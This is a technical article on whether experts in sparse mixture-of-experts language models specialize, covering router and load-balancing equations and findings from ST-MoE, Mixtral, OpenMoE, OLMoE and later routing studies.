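# Expert specialization in sparse mixture-of-experts language models

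## How a mixture-of-experts layer works and what specialization could mean

A mixture-of-experts language model is a neural network that predicts text using only a fraction of its parameters for each token, which is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. An ordinary ("dense") model passes every token through the same large block of weights, whereas a mixture-of-experts model has many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small learned router that picks a few of them for each token. Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton proposed a gate with several local experts in 1991, though in their version all the experts usually ran. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, built the sparse version for language from which current models descend.

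Despite the name, nobody assigns an expert a subject such as chemistry or French. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts*, stress that experts' roles develop during training and depend on the size of the experts, the routing, the training objective and the data. Which roles develop is an empirical question with practical consequences. If a model kept its knowledge of virology in a handful of identifiable experts, its developer could delete those experts before release and leave the rest alone. If the experts divide the work in some other way, for example with one handling commas and another verbs, deleting a few would not remove that knowledge as cleanly.

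### From one feed-forward network to many

Most current language models are Transformers, stacks of layers with two parts each. Attention moves information between tokens. The feed-forward network then works on each token separately. It takes the vector of numbers that represents the token at that depth, multiplies it by one matrix to get a longer vector, sets the negative entries to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length:

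$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_2 \max(0, W_1 x)$$

The layer adds the result to $x$ and passes the sum on. Newer models use smoother functions than the cut at zero, but this doesn't affect the description here. In the experts of Shazeer and colleagues, the input vector had 512 entries and the longer vector had 1,024, so each expert held 512 × 1,024 + 1,024 × 512 weights, about a million.

Enlarging a dense feed-forward network makes every token more expensive. A mixture-of-experts layer breaks that link by holding $N$ feed-forward networks $E_1, \dots, E_N$, usually of the same shape but with separate weights, and running only $k$ of them per token. The router is a single matrix $W_r$ with one row per expert. Multiplying it by the token's vector gives one score per expert, and a softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

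$$h(x) = W_r x, \qquad p_i(x) = \frac{e^{h_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{h_j(x)}}$$

Top-k routing keeps the set $\mathcal{T}$ of the $k$ experts with the highest $p_i(x)$, and the output is their weighted sum:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} p_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

*Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) uses this equation for the layer, although its own model sets $k = 1$. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) uses the same equation for an open model with 64 experts per layer, 8 of which run for each token.

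Suppose a layer has four experts, $k = 2$, and scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0. The softmax gives about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08, so the layer runs experts 1 and 2, skips the other two, and outputs $0.61\,E_1(x) + 0.22\,E_2(x)$. The two weights add up to only 0.83, and would add up to less if the scores were closer together, which needlessly shrinks the output. ElKady and colleagues explain that many models, including Mixtral and DeepSeek's, therefore rescale the chosen experts' weights to sum to one (here 0.73 and 0.27).

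An expert's score is the dot product of the token's vector with that expert's row in $W_r$, so each expert tends to receive tokens whose vectors point in a certain direction. The equations do not refer to topics or documents. The router also chooses experts separately at every layer, and expert 7 in layer 10 has no connection to expert 7 in layer 11. In practice, a "chemistry expert" in a deep model would have to be a set of experts spread over many layers.

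Adding experts can improve a model's predictions considerably with little extra computation. Shazeer and colleagues varied the number of experts but always ran four, which kept the computation per word roughly constant. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would represent the same uncertainty as the model's prediction, so lower is better. It fell from 45.0 with 4 experts to 35.7 with 256 and 34.1 with 4,096. Most of a sparse model's parameters are in its experts. OLMoE has 6.9 billion parameters and uses 1.3 billion per token, running 8 of every 64 experts. This implies that the experts hold about 6.4 billion parameters, more than nine tenths of the model. If a mixture-of-experts model stores knowledge in its weights, much of it should therefore be in the experts, which is some reason to look for it there.

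### Router collapse and the load-balancing loss

Without balancing, the router tends to use only a few experts. Early in training the experts differ only by random initialization, and some happen to receive more tokens. An expert learns only from the tokens it processes, so the busy ones improve while the idle ones stay as they were. The router trains on the same prediction error and raises the scores of whichever experts now help most, which sends them more tokens. Shazeer and colleagues observed this loop and measured its effect on a model with 256 experts. Without any balancing, the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load and perplexity was 39.8. With balancing, perplexity was about 35.6. Their balanced model with only 32 experts reached 39.7 with nearly the same amount of computation, so the unbalanced model gained nothing from its other 224 experts.

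Muennighoff and colleagues found the same thing in a modern Transformer. When they trained without a balancing term, all tokens in the first layer at first went to a single expert. A second expert later began to receive some, but the rest stayed "dead weights" that took up memory.

Collapse is also a hardware problem, because developers place experts on different chips and one overloaded chip delays the whole layer. Fedus and colleagues cap the number of tokens each expert processes at an even share of the batch times a safety factor. Tokens over the cap skip the layer.

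The standard remedy is an extra training loss. For a batch of tokens, let $f_i$ be the fraction that the router sends to expert $i$, and $P_i$ the average probability that the router gives expert $i$ over the same tokens. Then

$$L = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

When $k$ is greater than one, *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the token counts by $k$ so that the $f_i$ still sum to one. The formula uses both $f_i$ and $P_i$, which look nearly the same, because gradient training can adjust $P_i$ but not $f_i$, which comes from counting tokens. The derivative of $L$ with respect to $P_i$ is $N f_i$, so the loss pushes down hardest on the probabilities of the busiest experts. Developers add $L$ to the prediction loss with a small weight. Fedus and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and chose 0.01, which Muennighoff and colleagues also use.

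With four experts, one expert per token, and the simplifying assumption that $f_i = P_i$, the values run as follows:

| Shares of the four experts | Sum of squared shares | $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.34 | 1.36 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 4 |

Under that assumption, $L$ equals one plus the squared coefficient of variation of the shares (their standard deviation divided by their mean, 0.6 in the middle row). Shazeer and colleagues had used a closely related loss that penalized the squared coefficient of variation directly. Fedus and colleagues describe even use as the minimum of $L$, which is right as long as $f$ and $P$ move together but can fail in contrived cases. Suppose half the tokens give three experts almost equal probabilities, slightly favoring expert 1, and the other half split theirs almost equally between experts 2 and 3, slightly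 favoring expert 2. Expert 3 never runs, yet $L$ is 0.875, lower than its value of 1 under even use.

The load-balancing loss does not measure what the experts do with their tokens. It would equal 1 whether the router split tokens evenly by subject, by first letter or by coin toss. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026), a survey written with the help of an AI system, likewise notes that low variation in load is good for throughput but does not necessarily indicate useful specialization.

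Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that balancing, which forces roughly equal use of experts, could keep them from specializing in domains, and that this may be why earlier work found little evidence of such specialization. In their own training data, code makes up about 101 billion of 4,060 billion tokens, or 2.5%. If 8 of 64 experts run on each token and the load is even, each expert handles 12.5% of tokens. An expert that ran on all the code and nothing else would have only a fifth of that share, so the balancing loss would push other text towards it. The pressure is soft, since a model can accept a slightly higher balancing loss if a specialist improves its predictions enough. It also depends on the stretch of text over which the developer evens out the load. Still, a balanced layer can more easily accommodate an expert in something common, like punctuation, than one in something rare,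 like virology.

### Five claims under one phrase

"Experts specialize" can refer to at least five claims, and much of the disagreement in the literature comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest form of specialization is *routing preference*, in which the router picks an expert more often for one kind of input than for others. To show it, a researcher runs labelled text through the model, counts how often each expert runs on each kind, and compares that with the expert's overall rate. For example, an OLMoE expert with an average load runs on 12.5% of tokens, so if it ran on 40% of tokens in code, it would have a clear preference for code. But different kinds of text contain different tokens. Code is full of brackets and indentation, so an expert for brackets will look like an expert for code unless the researcher compares the same tokens in different settings.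 In an extreme case, the first three expert layers of the models that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) use a fixed hash function to assign experts by the token's identity number. Those experts have an absolute preference for certain tokens, which the developers fixed before training began.

A *distinct function* is something that one expert computes and the others do not. Routing preference does not guarantee that an expert has one. ElKady and colleagues note that experts can receive similar numbers of tokens and still learn redundant functions. Evidence has to come from the experts' outputs. One can feed the same token vectors to several experts and compare their outputs, or swap one expert for another and measure how much worse the model predicts. A function found this way may not match any category that people have a name for.

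A subset of experts is *sufficient* for an ability if it can support that ability without the others. To test this, researchers remove the other experts and compare the reduced model with the full model and with one that keeps a random subset of the same size. They often use MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge across school and professional subjects, because its questions are already divided by subject. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) ran this test on an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, keeping the experts that the router favoured for each group of subjects. Accuracy fell by about 10 points with a quarter of the experts and by about 15 with an eighth. The favoured experts were therefore not sufficient, at least in that model and with that way of choosing them.

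To test *removability*, a researcher disables some experts and checks whether a chosen ability disappears while others stay. Disabling an expert usually means setting its score so low that the router never picks it. The token then goes to the expert with the next-highest score, so the experiment measures how well the remaining experts replace the disabled ones. Convincing evidence requires a large loss on the target ability, almost no loss on others, and a control in which the researcher disables an equal number of random experts.

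A subset of experts can be sufficient for a topic without being necessary for it, or the reverse. A subset might be enough to answer biology questions while the other experts hold a second copy of the same facts, so removing the subset would delete little. Or one expert might do a job that every biology answer needs, such as parsing the question, so removing it would ruin the model's answers on biology and everything else. How often the router picks an expert doesn't establish either property, and the model may lose an expert that is constantly picked for biology without harm.

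The strongest claim is *removal that survives relearning*, and it matters most in unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer has chosen knowledge. Safety research usually targets hazardous knowledge and uses WMDP, a four-way multiple-choice benchmark, as a proxy for it. Guessing scores 25%, but a model with that score may have lost either the knowledge or only the ability to access it. To find out which, a researcher fine-tunes the altered model on a modest amount of related text and measures how fast its score recovers. The baseline should be a model that never saw the material, because any capable model will learn some virology from a virology textbook. If the altered model recovers much faster than the baseline, it still had the knowledge in some form. This is the test that matters for a model with publicly downloadable weights, because anyone can fine-tune it.

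### Routed sparsity in the strongest models of 2026

Mixture-of-experts is the standard design among the leading open-weight models, meaning models whose developers release the trained weights. The table below lists the number of experts per layer. The counts for DeepSeek's models come from its own report, and those for Qwen (Alibaba), Kimi (Moonshot AI) and gpt-oss (OpenAI) come from Pan and colleagues. Mistral (2025) publishes the parameter totals for Mistral Large 3, but the model's expert count comes from ApX, a third-party specification sheet, and is less certain. Shared experts process every token regardless of the router. The last column gives the share of tokens that each routed expert processes if the load is perfectly even.

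| Model | Routed experts | Run per token | Shared | Total / active parameters | Even load per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 1 | 1.6T / 49B | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 256 | 6 | 1 | 284B / 13B | 2.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 384 | 8 | 1 | 1T / 32B | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-Next | 512 | 10 | 1 | 80B / 3B | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 128 | 8 | 0 | 235B / 22B | 6.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 128 | 4 | 1 | 675B / 41B | 3.1% |
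| gpt-oss-120b | 128 | 4 | 0 | 117B / 5.1B | 3.1% |

Kimi K2, Qwen3-Next, Qwen3-235B, gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Large 3 date from 2025. Mistral is retiring Large 3 in favour of Large 4. The last column is relevant to the squeeze described for OLMoE. If code made up 2.5% of the text, an expert with a quota of 1.6% or 2% could nearly fill or exceed it by running only on code. Sparser models leave more room for narrow experts, but that doesn't show that such experts exist.

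Several closed laboratories do not publish the architectures of their strongest models, so outsiders cannot confirm whether these models use experts or how many they have. In 2024, Muennighoff and colleagues described Google's Gemini 1.5 as a mixture-of-experts model but said only that OpenAI's GPT-4 was reportedly one.

Open-weight mixture-of-experts models appear to perform near the frontier. By its developers' own estimate, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in its strongest reasoning mode, falls marginally short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks and trails the best closed models by about three to six months. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of routing, because the models differ in data, size and much else. A controlled comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues is better evidence of that effect, though on a far smaller scale. Their sparse model matched the final quality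 of a dense model with the same number of active parameters after about a third of the tokens and in about half the time.

Compatibility with specialized or removable experts is a separate question, and the models in the table provide almost no evidence on it. Their developers chose sparsity to get more capacity for the same computation, and some of their choices may work against specialization. DeepSeek-V4, for example, uses a small extra loss that prevents extreme imbalance in expert use within any single sequence of text, which discourages the model from handling one document with a few experts. Grouping experts by subject adds a constraint that none of these models has, and the only way to measure its effect is to train comparable models with and without it. Wang and colleagues did so with a model that has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion per token, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more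 than a hundred times as many total parameters.

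## ST-MoE, Mixtral and OpenMoE: routing by token type

The first researchers to look for expert roles in sparse Transformers found roles tied to grammar and spelling far more easily than roles tied to subject matter. Between 2022 and 2024, three teams that had trained such models published routing analyses alongside their engineering results. All three analyses measured only routing preference, and each had its own limitations.

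### Experts for blanks, numbers and names

In *ST-MoE*, Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022) examined a Google model with 4.1 billion parameters. Its encoder, which reads the input, and its decoder, which writes the output, each have six sparse layers of 32 experts. The model was trained to fill in blanks. The encoder receives text in which a numbered marker, called a sentinel token, replaces each missing stretch, and the decoder has to produce the missing words. The researchers ran a batch of text through the trained model and read the lists of tokens each expert received.

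In the encoder, at least one expert in every sparse layer took mostly sentinel tokens. Others took mostly punctuation, conjunctions and articles, verbs, proper names, numbers, or visual words such as "dark" and "upper". Experts in the decoder did not specialize in this way. The entropy of sentinel routing supports this contrast. It is 0 if all sentinels go to one expert and about 3.5 if they spread evenly over 32. In the encoder, it was 2.2 in the first sparse layer, equivalent to an even spread over about nine experts, and 1.2 in the last, equivalent to about three. In the decoder, it was 3.4 in every layer, equivalent to about thirty.

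Zoph and colleagues suspect that the training setup caused the difference. Their load-balancing loss evens out expert use within small groups of sequences, and each group had 456 tokens in the decoder and 2,048 in the encoder. Sentinels also make up much more of the decoder's text. In their example of the task, two of the five target tokens are sentinels. With 32 experts, an even share is about 3% of the tokens, so an expert that took all the decoder's sentinels would be heavily overloaded.

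They also trained a version on web text in many languages. It had experts for sentinels, numbers, names and small grammatical words, regardless of language. One expert, for example, received both English "for" and French "pour". They found no expert for any single language, which they again attribute to the balancing. A group usually held two to four sequences, each in one language, so the loss pushed every expert to accept whatever languages were present. (Balancing over the whole batch usually gave worse balance and a worse model.) We therefore can't tell from this result whether experts would divide by language if the loss allowed it.

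The examples were also hand-picked. Many other experts had no clear role, and the paper doesn't give the proportion. The English training text came from the general web without subject labels, so the researchers could have spotted a medical expert only by recognizing it from a mixed list of tokens. A list of tokens without their sentences also can't show whether context affects routing. For example, "left" is listed for one verb expert, but we can't tell whether the router sends "left" to a different expert when it means a direction.

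### Almost no difference between subjects

Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B has eight experts in each of its 32 layers and runs two of them per token. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) looked for experts that specialize by subject. They took validation text from the Pile, which is grouped by source, and counted the share of tokens that went to each expert in the first, middle and last layers. To their surprise, the shares were very similar for physics and mathematics papers from ArXiv, biology abstracts from PubMed and philosophy papers. Only DM Mathematics, a synthetic set of mathematics problems, differed slightly, mostly in the first and last layers.

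Routing was more structured at the level of individual tokens. The router often sent all the pieces of "self" in Python code, or of "Question" in English, to the same expert. It always sent indentation to the same experts, most clearly in the first and last layers. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the router's behaviour was structured and syntactic.

They also counted how often two consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert, which would happen 12.5% of the time by chance. The rate was about 14% in the first layer for every subset, and between 24% and 28% in the middle layer. Neighbouring tokens are usually different, so routing by token identity alone should not raise the rate much above chance. The increase therefore hints that context matters in the middle layers, although uneven use of the experts could explain some of it.

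Mixtral was poorly suited to a search for narrow specialists because, under an even load, each of its experts receives a quarter of all tokens. The method was also coarse, since an expert could do different work in two subsets and still have the same share of tokens in both. This would happen if it handled anatomical terms in PubMed and Greek letters in ArXiv, and each made up a quarter of its subset. The analysis also covered only three of the 32 layers and did not look at combinations of experts.

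How Mixtral was trained may also matter. *OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) says its developers probably made it by "upcycling", which means copying a trained dense model's feed-forward network into every expert and continuing to train. Experts that start as copies would tend to stay alike. The evidence *OpenMoE* cites is a social media post, and the Mixtral paper says only that the model shares the architecture of the dense Mistral 7B. In any case, the flat result does not seem to be peculiar to Mixtral. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026), which studies gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, also reports that routing across Pile subsets stays close to the subsets' proportions in the corpus.

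### The same token to the same experts

OpenMoE is a family of fully open models. The main one has 8 billion parameters and 32 experts in each sparse layer. Each token uses two experts per sparse layer and about 2 billion parameters in total. Xue and colleagues plotted the model's routing by category. The plots were nearly flat for subsets of the training text, with slight exceptions such as expert 21, which received somewhat more code. Routing was similar across four programming languages but differed between natural languages. In a set of translated talks in 12 languages, text in both Chinese scripts went disproportionately to experts 5 and 16, and Japanese and Korean text to expert 14.

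Xue and colleagues then suspected that token IDs explained all of these patterns. A tokenizer gives every word or fragment a number, and different languages mostly use different numbers. When they plotted single tokens, the tokens were much more concentrated in particular experts. The fragment "ed" ends many words, and "an" can be an article or the start of "another", yet each went mainly to a few fixed experts. They called this *context-independent specialization* and concluded that the router assigns tokens by ID, not meaning.

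The tokens each expert received most often fitted this account. Expert 30's most frequent tokens included "have", "has" and "had", and expert 31's included "can", "will" and "would". Expert 21's included the equals sign and the line break, and Xue and colleagues attributed its mild preference for code to these symbols.

The routing also seemed to settle early. Xue and colleagues saved checkpoints every 200 billion tokens during a run of just over a trillion, and the plots for "ed" and "an" overlapped almost completely across them. This held even though, partway through, they had cut the share of code from about half to a fifth or less and switched from a mixture of blank-filling tasks to ordinary next-token prediction. They suggest that once an expert has learned to handle a token, sending the token elsewhere raises the prediction error, so training pushes it back to that expert. Fine-tuning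 on conversations did not appear to shift the routing either. Conversations overloaded some experts, which then dropped tokens late in the text, and fine-tuning did little to fix this.

The evidence does not establish that routing is context-independent. Xue and colleagues pooled all occurrences of each token and never compared the same token in two known contexts. If "an" goes mainly to four experts and two run each time, context could still determine which two. Their example tokens were mostly fragments and function words, which have little meaning for context to alter. They plotted the third sparse layer because the layers looked similar, but they did not measure how similar. If the first checkpoint came after 200 billion tokens, as the checkpoint spacing suggests, they inferred that routing settles around the warm-up phase without observing that period.

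They also found that some experts ran more often at certain positions in the text, and that neighbouring positions tended to use similar experts, much as in Mixtral. Token identity alone does not readily explain this.

### Parts of speech

Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, used part-of-speech labels instead of hand-picked examples. They ran 5,000 English sentences through six open models. For each part of speech in each layer, they found the $k$ experts that handled the most tokens of that kind, where $k$ is the number of experts the model runs per token, and calculated the percentage of those tokens that these experts handled. Perfectly even routing would give $k$ divided by the number of experts.

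| Model | Average share of the top $k$ experts | Share under even routing | Accuracy of part-of-speech prediction from routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 51.9% | 25.0% | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 50.2% | 25.0% | 0.84 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 48.5% | 12.5% | 0.89 |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 43.6% | 9.4% | 0.80 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 38.9% | 6.7% | 0.82 |
| OLMoE | 48.8% | 12.5% | 0.75 |

Punctuation was the most concentrated, with two of the 16 experts in one layer of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE handling 84.5% of it. Comparing these shares with even routing can overstate specialization, though, because an expert that receives many tokens of every kind would rank highly for every part of speech. Antoine and colleagues partly address this by also comparing each expert's mix of parts of speech with the mix in the whole corpus, and they find differences in all six models.

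For the last column, they trained a small classifier to guess a token's part of speech using only the list of experts it passed through. The accuracies are high, but simply giving each word form its most common part of speech scores 0.91, better than any of them. A router that reacted only to token identity could therefore produce this result. Their split between training and test data also allowed pieces of the same word to appear in both sets. They did not check whether a word such as "run" takes different routes as a noun and as a verb, which is needed to separate grammar from spelling. They tested only relatively short English sentences, none generated by the models themselves.

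### The same word in different contexts

If OpenMoE's claim holds in general, changing the surrounding text should not change a token's route. Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas (2024), in *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context*, tested this on Switch Transformers, which send each token to one expert per layer, using models with 8 to 128 experts per layer. They took pairs of words that people had rated for similarity and measured how well those ratings correlated with the similarity of the two words' routing probabilities. In the encoder, the correlation averaged 0.28 for words in isolation and 0.38 for the same words in sentences. In the decoder, the average barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.23, but results varied between models. The correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.38 with 64 experts and fell from 0.30 to 0.15 with 32.

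Most of those pairs consist of two different words, so they don't hold the token fixed. To do that, Arnold and colleagues used a dataset in which one word appears in two sentences, sometimes with the same meaning and sometimes with another. Routing was more similar when the meaning was the same, and the difference was larger in the encoder than in the decoder. This is direct evidence against strict context independence. But they compared the router's probabilities, which can shift without changing which expert runs. Their evidence also comes from Switch Transformers, which are blank-filling models whose encoder sees the words on both sides. OpenMoE and nearly all current language models see only the words before, and Arnold and colleagues warn against extending their findings to such models.

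Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, studied a current model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers and runs eight of the 256 routed experts in each layer per token. They asked it for a C function that sorts an array and branched the generation wherever the model was uncertain about the next token, which gave 851 finished programs. They then compared the sets of eight experts used at corresponding positions in pairs of programs by Jaccard similarity, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets that share four experts score 4/12, or 0.33, and two random sets score about 0.016 on average.

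The table gives the similarity for programs that compile to different machine instructions.

| Layer | Same token at both positions | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 26 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 38 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

Two occurrences of the same token share between six and seven of their eight experts in the first layer, and between four and five by layer 38. Different tokens share one or two in the first layer and about three in layer 14. Context matters more in deeper layers, but at every layer a shared token matters much more than a shared context.

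Hayashi and colleagues compare the figures for different tokens with random choice and find an overlap 11 times higher on average, which they attribute to the common prompt. Random choice is a weak baseline, because one expert in layer 14 ran at 67% of all positions, so two unrelated tokens would often share it whatever the prompt. A comparison with programs from unrelated prompts would separate the two explanations. The effect on identical tokens is more convincing. In 20 pairs of programs with the same beginning, the similarity for identical tokens fell from 0.58 just after the programs split to 0.29 two hundred tokens later, as the preceding text diverged. All of these results come from one model and one programming task.

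Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, tried a simpler test on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They put the word "apple" into an everyday sentence and into a programming context and plotted which experts ran in each layer. The two sets of experts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later layers. They found a similar pattern for a six-token phrase in everyday and medical settings. Two examples are too few to estimate the average size of the effect, but strict context independence would allow no such changes.

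Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, had models attempt each problem 64 times and compared the routes, or sets of experts that ran, when the model produced one particular token. At the token that ends a Qwen model's reply, routes clustered by problem, and fewer than 5% of nearest neighbours belonged to a different problem. At the marker that opens the final answer in gpt-oss, routes separated by low, medium and high reasoning-effort settings, with under 1% mixing.

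These results do not decisively refute OpenMoE's claim, because they concern the token the model writes rather than the token the router reads. A language model processes one token to predict the next, so when it writes the end-of-reply token, the router is reading the token before it, perhaps a digit in one problem and a bracket in another. Chen and colleagues state that they record routes this way, so some of the separation between problems could come from differences in the input token. The result for reasoning effort is harder to explain by input differences, because the marker in gpt-oss is three tokens long, and when the model writes the later tokens, the router is reading earlier tokens of the same marker.

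### Why the influence of context grows with depth

The arithmetic of the router explains most of the trend. At any layer, the token's vector is the sum of its embedding $e$, which the model looks up from the token ID, and everything that earlier parts of the network have added, $c$. If $w_i$ is expert $i$'s row in the router matrix, its score splits in two:

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot e + w_i \cdot c$$

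The first term is the same in every sentence that contains the token. The second varies with the sentence, because attention adds information from other tokens. At the first layer only one round of attention has contributed, and $c$ is usually small compared with $e$. Each later layer adds more. Suppose the embedding of "apple" puts expert A two points ahead of expert B. If context can shift the difference by half a point, A wins in every sentence. If deeper in the network it can shift the difference by three points, B wins in some sentences. (Earlier feed-forward layers also add to $c$, and part of what they add depends on the token, so $c$ is not pure context.)

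The router only reacts to directions in these vectors. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick start from this fact to argue more broadly that expert use mirrors the geometry of hidden states. It also means that in the early layers, where the embedding dominates, a learned router does roughly what a lookup table would do. This may be why DeepSeek-V4 can route its first three expert layers by a hash of the token ID. Consistent with this, Antoine and colleagues found that in three of their six models, removing the early layers' routes hurt part-of-speech prediction more than removing the late layers' routes.

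The trend partly reverses near the output. Arnold and colleagues found that the effect of context in the encoder was strongest in the middle layers and a little weaker towards the end. When Hayashi and colleagues compared programs that compile to identical instructions, the similarity for identical tokens fell from 0.83 in layer 0 to 0.58 in layer 26, then recovered to 0.67 in layer 34. Jiang and colleagues offer a reason in their discussion of Mixtral. Vectors in the last layer correlate strongly with the output embeddings, which the model uses to choose the next token, so routing there may again depend on token identity, but that of the next token.

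### Was OpenMoE undertrained?

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick believe that OpenMoE's result "arises from insufficient training". They don't test this, but the 8-billion-parameter OpenMoE's score on MMLU lends it some support. The model scored 26.2%, where guessing gives 25%. A weak model may add little useful context to its vectors, so its routing would depend mainly on token identity.

But the MMLU score understates how much the model had learned. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the model scored 32.7, against 29.7 for OpenLLaMA-3B, a dense model with more active parameters that was trained on about the same number of tokens. The routing of "ed" and "an" also did not drift towards context between checkpoints, as one might expect if training had simply stopped too soon. Xue and colleagues found clear context-independent specialization in DeepSeekMoE as well, which a different laboratory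 trained from scratch, so undertraining would have to explain the specialization in that model too.

Hayashi and colleagues suggest instead that OpenMoE's developers missed the effect because they reported a single layer. This explanation is also incomplete. OpenMoE has a sparse layer only in every sixth block, so the third sparse layer is a dozen or more blocks deep, where context should have some influence.

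Much of the disagreement probably comes from how Xue and colleagues measured routing. They pooled each token's occurrences over many sentences, found that a few experts were used often and the rest rarely, and concluded that routing is independent of context. Pooling would show the same pattern even in Qwen3.5, where two occurrences of a token share about half their experts or more at most depths. The OpenMoE data support the weaker claim that token identity strongly influences routing, which is consistent with the later studies. Undertraining may have strengthened the pattern in OpenMoE. Repeating the "apple" test on each of its public checkpoints could show whether context begins to matter as training goes on, but neither Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick nor Hayashi and colleagues did this.

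## OLMoE: measuring preference for a domain

Mixtral and OpenMoE routed text from different subject areas in almost the same way. When Muennighoff and colleagues analysed the finished OLMoE model, however, they found experts that ran far more often on scientific papers, code or books than they would if the text were spread evenly across experts. They also released the weights, training data and intermediate checkpoints, which made OLMoE a convenient test case. Later researchers have applied their measure to other models, and some have reached quite different conclusions about OLMoE itself.

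### The share of a domain's tokens

The measure is a simple proportion. For an expert $E_i$ and a domain $D$, such as code from GitHub,

$$S(E_i, D) = \frac{N_{E_i,D}}{N_D}$$

where $N_D$ is the number of tokens from that domain and $N_{E_i,D}$ is the number of those tokens for which $E_i$ is among the top $k$ experts. If an expert runs on 300 out of 1,000 tokens of code, it scores 30% for code.

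OLMoE runs 8 of 64 experts per token in each layer, so even routing would send 12.5% of tokens to each expert. Mixtral runs 2 of 8, so its baseline is 25%. OLMoE therefore has more room to show a preference, since its experts can reach eight times their baseline and Mixtral's only four. Because each token uses eight experts, the experts' shares of a domain's tokens add up to 800% in each OLMoE layer, so a higher share for one expert means lower shares for others.

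In OLMoE, many experts ran on far more or far less than 12.5% of the tokens from specific domains. The most extreme was the first expert in layer 0, which ran on nearly 100% of tokens from arXiv papers. In layer 7, about halfway through the model, text from GitHub and arXiv often went to the same experts. Expert use was much more even on C4, a general web crawl. The load-balancing loss, which is lower when use is more even, was 9.09 on C4, 13.85 on GitHub and 14.48 on Wikipedia before weighting.

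Mixtral's experts each received close to 25% of the tokens in every domain and layer that Muennighoff and colleagues examined. They suspect that upcycling from a dense model is the reason.

OLMoE's training mixture helps explain how its experts could have strong domain preferences despite the balancing loss. Web pages make up about 95% of the tokens, so the loss mostly acts on web text. ArXiv papers make up about 0.5%, so an expert that took every arXiv token, instead of an even share of one eighth, would raise its overall load by less than half a percentage point.

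The same arithmetic weakens the impression that layer 0 has an arXiv expert. If that expert has an average load, it processes 12.5% of all tokens. ArXiv papers make up at most 0.5% of all tokens, so they would account for at most about 4% of the tokens the expert processes. The score measures the share of a domain's tokens that an expert processes, which is easy to confuse with the share of the expert's tokens that come from that domain.

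### Domains and vocabularies

Some domain preferences come from particular words. Muennighoff and colleagues also computed, for each token, how often the router ranked each expert first. In layer 7, it ranked expert 43 first for 95% of occurrences of "Iraq" and 90% of "Lebanon". It usually ranked expert 7 first for "God", "Quran" and "Holy", and expert 3 first for "brother", "daughter" and "father". It tended to rank expert 4 first for terms from measurement and data, such as "sq", "PCR" and "median".

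These lists partly explain the domain scores. Expert 3 was among the three most used experts in layer 7 on books, where family words are common. Expert 4 was little used on books, and its measurement terms are common in scientific papers and probably in code. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that specialization by word and by domain are closely linked, because a domain usually has its own distribution of words. An expert for family words would therefore look like an expert for fiction under their domain measure.

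The groupings are still more semantic than the punctuation and verb experts that Zoph and colleagues listed for ST-MoE. Religion and Middle Eastern geography are close to subject areas. But the lists come from a 0.5% sample of C4's validation data, and the published table shows ten of the layer's 64 experts.

Vocabulary is a poor explanation for the arXiv result in layer 0, because "the", "of" and commas are common in both scientific papers and web pages. If an expert receives nearly all of these tokens in papers but a much smaller share on the web, the router must be responding to something besides token identity. It has some information about the surrounding text, because one attention layer precedes it. The comparison requires the same expert's score on C4, since an expert that also received a very large share of web tokens would not show that the router uses context. The arXiv result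 is also somewhat at odds with the nearly flat routing across Pile subsets that Lasy and colleagues reported for OLMoE.

### Does little overlap in routing mean little redundancy?

Muennighoff and colleagues infer from the domain scores that OLMoE's experts have little redundant knowledge, since they specialize in different kinds of data. They suggest that Mixtral, whose scores are flat, may have more redundancy. They also measured co-activation, which is the fraction of the tokens processed by one expert that another expert in the same layer also processes. Co-activation was low except in a few pairs, such as two experts that both handle connecting words and reach 60%. They take the low co-activation as another possible sign of little redundancy.

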